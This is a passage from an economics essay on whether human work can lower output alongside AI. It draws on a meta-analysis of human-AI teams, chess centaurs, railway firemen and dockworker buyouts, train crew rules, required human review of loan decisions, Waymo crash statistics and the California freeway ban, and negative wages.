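People did considerably better with AI than without it (first row), so working with AI can look like a success even when the person is making the results worse. A manager who compared only those two results would keep the human-AI team, although in many experiments the AI alone would have done better than either the team or the person alone.

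The fourth row matters most for the question of negative value. Where AI was better than people, adding a person made the results worse by a medium-sized amount, whereas chess players in a world final did no real damage. The person's marginal product, as measured in the experiment, was negative if the AI could have done the task alone at no greater cost.

Some of the average loss could be an artefact of the method. Picking the better of two measured scores sets the baseline slightly too high, because luck helps decide which score is higher. This bias matters most when people and AI are about equally good. It is unlikely to explain the whole loss where AI was better, or the gain where people were better.

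Teams clearly did better on creative tasks than on decision tasks, when measured against the better partner working alone. In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, such as whether a review was genuine, and in creative tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Teams did worse than the better partner on decisions. On creative tasks they did better on average, but that gain is uncertain because there were only 34 results and the confidence interval includes zero.

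Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that this is because creative work has separate jobs for the person and the AI. A person can decide what a picture should show while the AI fills in the details. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and then the person chose between the two decisions.

### Knowing when to defer

Two tasks from one set of experiments show how much depends on that choice. People had to spot fake hotel reviews in one task and classify pictures of birds in the other. The AI was equally accurate at both, and the researchers used the same interface and pool of participants. The first, second and fourth rows below are measured results, and the other two are calculated. The third row shows how people would have done by choosing at random between their own answer and the AI's. The fifth shows how they would have done by choosing the right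 answer whenever either had it, assuming that people and AI made their mistakes independently.

| | Fake hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| People alone | 55% | 81% |
| Choosing at random | 64% | 77% |
| People with AI | 69% | 90% |
| Choosing perfectly | 88% | 95% |

When choosing answers about the birds, people raised their accuracy by nine percentage points and came close to the best result possible with those two sets of answers. With the reviews, they did better than random choice but worse than if they had accepted all the AI's answers.

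A review is either fake or genuine, so when a person and the AI disagree, one of them must be right. Under the same assumption, the AI would be right in about 69% of these disagreements. If people kept their answers whenever the AI agreed with them, they must have chosen correctly in only about 60% of disagreements to reach 69% accuracy overall. They would have been more accurate if they had always accepted the AI's answer.

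Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who knows birds can recognise an absurd answer, but someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding whether the AI is right. If this explanation is correct, people will tend to be worst at supervising machines on the tasks where machines outperform them. The explanation is a hypothesis, since the meta-analysis shows the pattern without testing its cause, but the bird and fake-review tasks fit it well.

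People sometimes accept bad advice because they rely heavily on the AI's suggestion and don't look for more information, as Günes did in the freestyle game. At other times they ignore good advice because they dislike or distrust automation, as participants did in the experiment on spotting lies described earlier. Telling people to trust AI more, or less, would reduce one kind of mistake and increase the other.

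Practice may explain why chess players did so much less harm. A chess player who overrules the engine and loses can review the game, find the bad move and learn from it. Players in the correspondence finals had done this for years. Many participants in the experiments were students or people recruited online, and some studies measured accuracy on as few as 15 images, which leaves little time to learn where an unfamiliar AI is weak. But expertise alone does not seem to be enough, since some experiments used doctors, and Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant.

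### Arrangements that work better

Many studies have tested giving people more information about the AI's answer, such as an explanation or the AI's confidence level. On average, neither made a significant difference to the teams' performance. An explanation helps only someone who can tell a good one from a bad one, so the same difficulty remains.

Another approach is to divide the task in advance, so that the AI does the parts it is better at and nobody has to choose between two complete answers. Only three of the 106 experiments did this. Their four results averaged +0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to +0.87. That is promising after so many losses, but four results are too few to show whether the approach works.

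Freestyle players arrived at similar arrangements by themselves. In one, the engine proposed moves and the person chose only between those it rated as equal. A bad choice then does little harm, at least by the engine's evaluation, while a good one can bring in knowledge that the engine lacks. In another, the person did their work before the game. Nickel found that centaurs owed most of their advantage to the opening, where preparation matters most, and 20 of their 24 wins against engines came when they had White. Nine of the entrants who usually played as centaurs also let an engine play alone when they were busy. Their opening preparation could still help the engine, and they couldn't make mistakes during the game.

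Both arrangements limit how much of the machine's good work a person can undo. Sending people only the cases where the AI's confidence is low, as in the fact-checking study discussed earlier, also does this if people are better than the AI at those cases.

### How far the results carry over to work in 2026

The experiments in the meta-analysis ended in 2023, and AI has become much more capable since then. Adding a person made results worse in tasks where AI outperformed people, and AI now outperforms people in many more tasks. If this pattern still holds, adding a person would now make results worse in more of them. People may also have learned to defer to AI more, as chess players did. In that case the loss would shrink towards zero, but people still wouldn't improve the results.

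The average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. Nearly 98% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance, and the factors the researchers examined explain only part of it. The selection of studies also biases the average against teams of people and AI, because every experiment had to measure people and AI separately, which excludes any task that neither can do without the other. The experimenters also chose tasks they could score easily, and these may not resemble the way firms use AI.

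The studies usually measured accuracy, and some measured error rates or quality. None of these measures includes the value of having someone accountable for a decision. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that comparing people who use AI with people alone can be the useful comparison where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. If a doctor has to make the diagnosis, the hospital needs to know whether AI improves the doctor's work. On average, AI did improve people's work in these studies.

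Machines are also still worse than people at much of the work people do. On the Remote Labor Index described earlier, even the best agent of November 2026 failed to match a human professional on more than half of the projects. The results of Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that where people are still better, a person and a machine together can outperform either alone, as they did in the bird example.

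The employer still has to find out which cases those are. One way would be to ask a model the same question several times and pass it to a person only if the answers differ, but this would miss any mistake the model made every time.

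## When people cannot simply be left out

If workers spoil a machine's results, their employer can prevent further losses by taking them off the job. But a contract or a law may require a worker, and drivers stuck behind someone slow cannot take that person off the road. Free disposal fails in these cases, so a person's presence may leave someone else worse off.

### Firemen on diesel locomotives

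Firemen loaded the fuel on early locomotives, a job that diesel engines made unnecessary. American railways began using diesels in the late 1920s. From 1933 the firemen's union negotiated agreements to keep its members on board, and in 1937 almost every railway signed a national one, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Brotherhood of Railroad Trainmen v. Akron & Barberton Belt Railroad Company* (D.C. Circuit, 1967). By the early 1960s nearly all locomotives were diesels. The railways put the yearly cost of firemen and other workers they didn't need at $500 million, according to Time's *An End to Featherbedding*, or $600 million, according to The Harvard Crimson's *The Railroads* (1963).

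In 1963 Congress forced the two sides into arbitration, which it had never done before in peacetime. The arbitrators decided that almost all the 33,000 firemen on diesel freight and yard trains were "not necessary", Time reported. They let the railways abolish 90% of the posts, but anyone with more than ten years' service could stay for life, and those with at least two years were guaranteed a comparable job. The rest received severance pay. The railways removed 18,000 firemen and paid out about $36 million, an average of $2,000 per fireman.

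Nobody seems to have argued that firemen made trains run worse. If the railways were right, a fireman's work had a marginal product of zero, and they lost what they paid him. Yet while the agreement lasted, hiring him was worthwhile. Suppose a trip earned $500 before paying the fireman $20. The railway could run the train with a fireman and keep $480, or leave it in the yard and earn nothing. The rule made him valuable to the railway, even though it would have earned $20 more without the rule.

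If a required worker costs *w* to employ and also destroys output worth *h*, the employer gains *w* + *h* by ending the requirement and would pay up to that amount. Only a payment larger than the wages saved therefore proves that the worker did harm. The firemen's $36 million doesn't show whether they did harm, partly because arbitrators set the terms. On the docks, employers and workers agreed on a price themselves.

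### What dock employers paid for

Dockworkers on the American West Coast had won strict rules about how they loaded ships. According to Carlsson, in *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, crews of eight were normal even though most jobs needed only two or four people at a time, so four worked while the other four drank coffee and played cards. *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (Keesling, 1979) explains that cargo already stacked on pallets also had to touch the dock, where dockworkers unpacked or repacked the pallets on their way to or from the ship.

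The card players added nothing, but they didn't slow the loading. Repacking a sound pallet slowed it and left the cargo unchanged. If the repacking delayed the ship, those hours of work had a negative marginal product. This is one of the clearest real examples of labour with negative value, and it lasted because the employers had no right to stop it.

The employers bought that right under the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960). They paid $5 million a year for five and a half years, on top of $1.5 million already collected, for a total of $29 million. In return, the union gave up multiple handling, accepted machines and smaller crews, and agreed that employers need not hire "unnecessary men". If the union broke the agreement, employers could withhold up to $13,650 for each day of the breach, roughly a day's share of the yearly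 $5 million.

Carlsson estimates that the agreement saved the industry about $200 million by 1966, so employers paid around 15 cents for each dollar they saved. Such a bargain can settle anywhere between the least the workers will accept and the most the employers will pay, so the price is a poor measure of what the old rules cost. The savings are a better measure, but they combine the wages of idle workers, the delays and the benefits of new machinery. Time's *The Man Who Made The Most of Automation* describes a ship that had taken twelve shifts to load with containers using gangs of 14, and now took two shifts with a single gang of ten.

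Keesling's figures show that the dockers' hours rose at first, from 23.8 million in 1960 to 26.7 million in 1966, because trade was growing. Much of the fund was meant to top up their pay if machines left them short of hours. In 1966, $13 million of it was still unspent, so the union shared most of that out at $1,200 each. Hours later fell, and by 1977 dockers were handling nearly three times as much cargo as in 1960 in half the hours.

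Over a third of the dockers voted against the 1960 agreement. The writer Eric Hoffer, who worked on the docks, said his generation had "no right to give away, or sell for money" conditions it had inherited. The payments went to registered dockers, while people who might have taken such jobs in the 1970s received nothing. A buyout price therefore depends on who holds the right to the work, and workers whom an employer can dismiss freely have no such right to sell.

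Similar bargains followed. On the East Coast, the dockers' union accepted machinery in 1968 in exchange for benefits meant to offset lost work, according to the Second Circuit's *New York Shipping Association, Inc*. West Coast employers obtained the right to automate whole terminals from 2008, again in return for benefits. The Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract* cites a study in which dockers' paid hours grew more than twice as much at automated terminals as at others between 2015 and 2021. However, the association represents employers, and the automated terminals may have drawn ships away from the others.

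### A second person in the cab

American train crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s. A 2024 federal regulation generally stops them from shrinking further, and the Eleventh Circuit appeals court upheld it in August 2026 (*Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration*). Large railways may run a train with one person only if they satisfy the regulator that this is "as safe or safer". Small railways face easier requirements for some trains.

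On a normal journey the engineer controls the train almost alone. The second person, the conductor, deals with dispatchers, looks after the cars and handles anything unusual, such as a mechanical fault. If we measure output in tons delivered, the conductor may add almost nothing for years. The regulator became interested in crew size after an oil train with a one-person crew derailed at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec in 2013 and the fire killed 47 people.

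The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds "Full Crew" Railroad Regulation, 2-1* objects that no substantial data show that a second crew member is necessary. The regulator had said in 2019 that its accident records did not establish that one-person crews were less safe. But records can hardly settle the question. Suppose a conductor costs $100,000 a year and prevents a $1 billion disaster once in 10,000 years of work. The expected saving then just equals the conductor's cost. If the country's one-person crews did a combined 500 years of work each year, we would expect only one such disaster every two decades, so a clean record would be little evidence either way.

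### Required decisions and signatures

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. A lender that wants to fully automate loan decisions may therefore have to employ a human reviewer.

The careful reviewer from the earlier illustration adds about 15 wrong decisions in every 1,000 when the machine is 99% accurate. If each wrong decision costs the lender $200 and the reviewer is paid $2,000 for the 1,000 reviews, the review costs $5,000, or $5 per applicant. Output figures would include only this loss. But applicants may value having someone who can listen to them and answer for the decision. If this is worth more than $5 to them on average, the reviewer does more good than harm.

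The lender could estimate that value by offering a discount to applicants who agree to a fully automated decision. If nearly everyone accepted a $2 discount, the reviewer would probably be worth less than they cost. Without such a test, neither side knows the value.

A lender could avoid the errors a reviewer introduces by telling the reviewer to approve whatever the machine proposes. Accuracy would return to 99%, but the reviewer would only be signing off on the machine's decisions. Guidance from European data protection authorities rules this out, because the reviewer must have the authority to change the decision. That authority also lets the reviewer overturn correct decisions. Requiring real accountability therefore means accepting some of these errors, although better ways of dividing the work can reduce them.

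Counting only results also ignores consent. A patient who refuses an operation may lower the hospital's survival rate, but we would not normally say that the patient's participation made the treatment worse. Patients are entitled to decide what happens to their own bodies, and respecting that right is part of good treatment even though the survival rate doesn't measure it.

### Sharing the road

A cart that does $20 worth of haulage a day causes no delay on a street where everything moves at walking pace. Suppose the street fills with motor traffic, and the cart now holds up 300 drivers a day for two minutes each, or ten hours in total. If the drivers' time is worth $3 an hour, the delay costs them $30, so the cart causes a net loss of $10 a day. The horse is as strong as before and its owner still earns $20, so the owner has no reason to stop using the cart.

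A government can exclude the cart even though the drivers can't. Britain, for instance, bans horse riders, cyclists and pedestrians from its motorways, and many cities keep horse-drawn vehicles off particular streets. Such a ban restores free disposal, so the harm stops and the horse's value on that road rises from below zero to zero.

Human drivers could one day be in the horse's position. Waymo's cars had covered 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The company calculates that they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance (0.67 per million miles instead of 3.77). The comparison adjusts for human crashes not reported to the police and for where in each city the cars drive, though the company accepts that no perfect comparison exists.

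An independent study supports this result but found a smaller difference. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a safety institute funded by American insurers, found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police over about 50 million miles. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the driverless cars had 4% more crashes than people.

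Many of the remaining crashes seem to be the fault of people. *Rise of the machines* found that Waymo's cars hit other vehicles from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. If human drivers hit others from behind about as often as others hit them, the other vehicle hit the Waymo in roughly seven out of eight of Waymo's rear-end crashes. By Waymo's own figures, nearly half of its injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions.

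Whether this gives human driving a negative value depends on the alternative. The two rates differ by 3.1 injury crashes per million miles, so if each crash cost $200,000, a human driver would cause an extra 62 cents of harm per mile. If a driverless car could make the same trip for the same price, using a human driver lowers the trip's total value, and strangers bear part of the loss. The trip may still be well worth the risk when no such car is available. A government could charge drivers for the danger instead of banning them, for example through higher insurance premiums.

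So far, however, driverless cars rather than human drivers have lost access to a road. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three of them had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. In *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, Kelety (2026) reports similar incidents in May. Waymo, which says the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries, also paused its freeway service in other states. Its cars kept driving in Californian cities, and the freeway ban will last until the company shows that it has fixed the problem.

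The ban does not contradict the safety figures, because the human crash rates behind the 82% leave out freeways. A car can be very good at avoiding crashes on city streets and still be dangerous to a road crew. But the two cases suggest that politics will affect who has to leave the road. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, GHSA, an association of state road-safety officials, complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Human drivers can also vote, so banning them would probably require a much larger difference in safety than banning horses did.

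### Surroundings built for machines

A horse can pull as much today as one could in 1900, but its work is worth less in a modern city because stables, water troughs and places to tie it up are now hard to find.

The same thing happened to San Francisco's dockers. Containers need big cranes, storage space and direct road and rail connections, and Oakland, across the bay, had these. Carlsson writes that shipping companies had largely abandoned San Francisco's old waterfront by the mid-1970s. Its dockers could still stow sacks in a hold as well as ever, but they had few ships left to load.

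In an office, a worker's surroundings include other workers. Suppose a clerk takes 8 minutes to handle a request, and so handles 60 in an eight-hour day. If AI systems that exchange data in a form people can't read replace most of the clerk's colleagues, the clerk might need another 16 minutes per request to translate the data. Output would fall to 20 requests a day, even though the clerk is as skilled as before. That is still above zero, and software that translated the data would restore most of the lost output.

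Keeping a workplace fit for people can also cost money. A warehouse staffed only by robots could be dark, with its shelves closer together. Suppose the lighting, wide aisles and safety barriers that people need cost the owner $1,000 a day, and each worker produces $100 a day more than their pay.

| People employed | Work added per day | Cost of a layout for people | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | $1,500 | $1,000 | $500 |
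| 10 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| 8 | $800 | $1,000 | −$200 |
| 1 | $100 | $1,000 | −$900 |

With eight people, each still adds $100, so sending one home makes the loss bigger. Sending all eight home and rebuilding the warehouse for robots ends the loss. The number of workers may therefore fall slowly until those who remain lose their jobs together, even though no individual worker ever lost the warehouse money. The table leaves out the cost of rebuilding, which would delay the change.

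A private owner can leave people out if their presence causes a loss, so the loss cannot last. A city cannot exclude its residents, because they have a right to be there whether or not they work. Pavements and crossings take up space that driverless traffic could use, but they are a cost of letting people live in the city, not of employing them.

### Resources that could run machines instead

A more radical argument is that the land and energy that support a person could run machines that produce more than the person does. For example, the resources that keep someone alive for a day might run machines that make goods worth 30, while the person's work adds 5. Newman's question to Smith about feeding workers was of this kind, and Barnett's point about competition for land leads to the same worry.

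| Use of the resources | Machines produce | Person produces | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support a person who works | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Support a person who does not work | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run machines | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The person's labour is worth 5, the difference between the first two rows. Keeping the person alive takes 30 in machine-made goods, the difference between the last two rows, whether or not they work. Their work reduces the overall loss from 30 to 25.

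The distinction made little practical difference for horses. A farmer owned both the animal and its feed and could choose to keep neither, as American farmers did when they turned feed acreage over to other uses. Slave owners could make a similar calculation about people. The calculation is wrong for a free person because it treats the person's food as waste, when economies produce food so that people can eat it. The total in the table includes the machines' goods but not the value of the meals, heating and housing that the same resources would have provided.

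Whether people lose their upkeep depends on who owns the resources. A person who owns the land and energy they need can refuse a machine owner's offer of 30 for them, or sell some and live better than before. If somebody else owns the resources and the person has only the 5 they earn, they can't afford what they need, even though their labour is worth the same in both cases. Public ownership or a shared income from natural resources would put everyone closer to the first case, provided the law still protected people's claims when using the resources for machines would be more profitable.

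### What a negative wage looks like

The 1966 dock agreement came close to charging people for working. It offered $13,000 on retirement to anyone aged 62 or over with 25 years' service, but the payment fell by $83.33 for every month an eligible docker stayed on, up to a maximum reduction of $3,000 after three years. Under the earlier agreement, as Time describes it, a docker could retire at 62 and draw $220 a month for three years, or work until 65 and collect the same total of $7,920. Even with the 1966 reduction, dockers gained financially by working, because their wages were far above $83 a month.

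A truly negative wage means that the worker pays the employer. People now pay British heritage railways for a day of helping to drive and fire a steam locomotive. An experienced crew has to supervise them and would work faster alone. Suppose this costs the railway $60 per visitor, and a visitor would pay up to $200 for the experience. Any price in between leaves both better off, and the visitor's wage for the day is between −$60 and −$200.

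So a negative marginal product does not always lead to exclusion. People can keep doing work they do badly if their enjoyment outweighs the cost and they have another source of income.

Others have paid to work because they expected to earn more later. English families often paid a craftsman to take on an apprentice, whose work was at first worth less than the time the craftsman spent on them. If machines made a trained craftsman's skill worthless too, there would be no financial reason to pay for an apprenticeship, and only people who liked the craft for its own sake would still do so.
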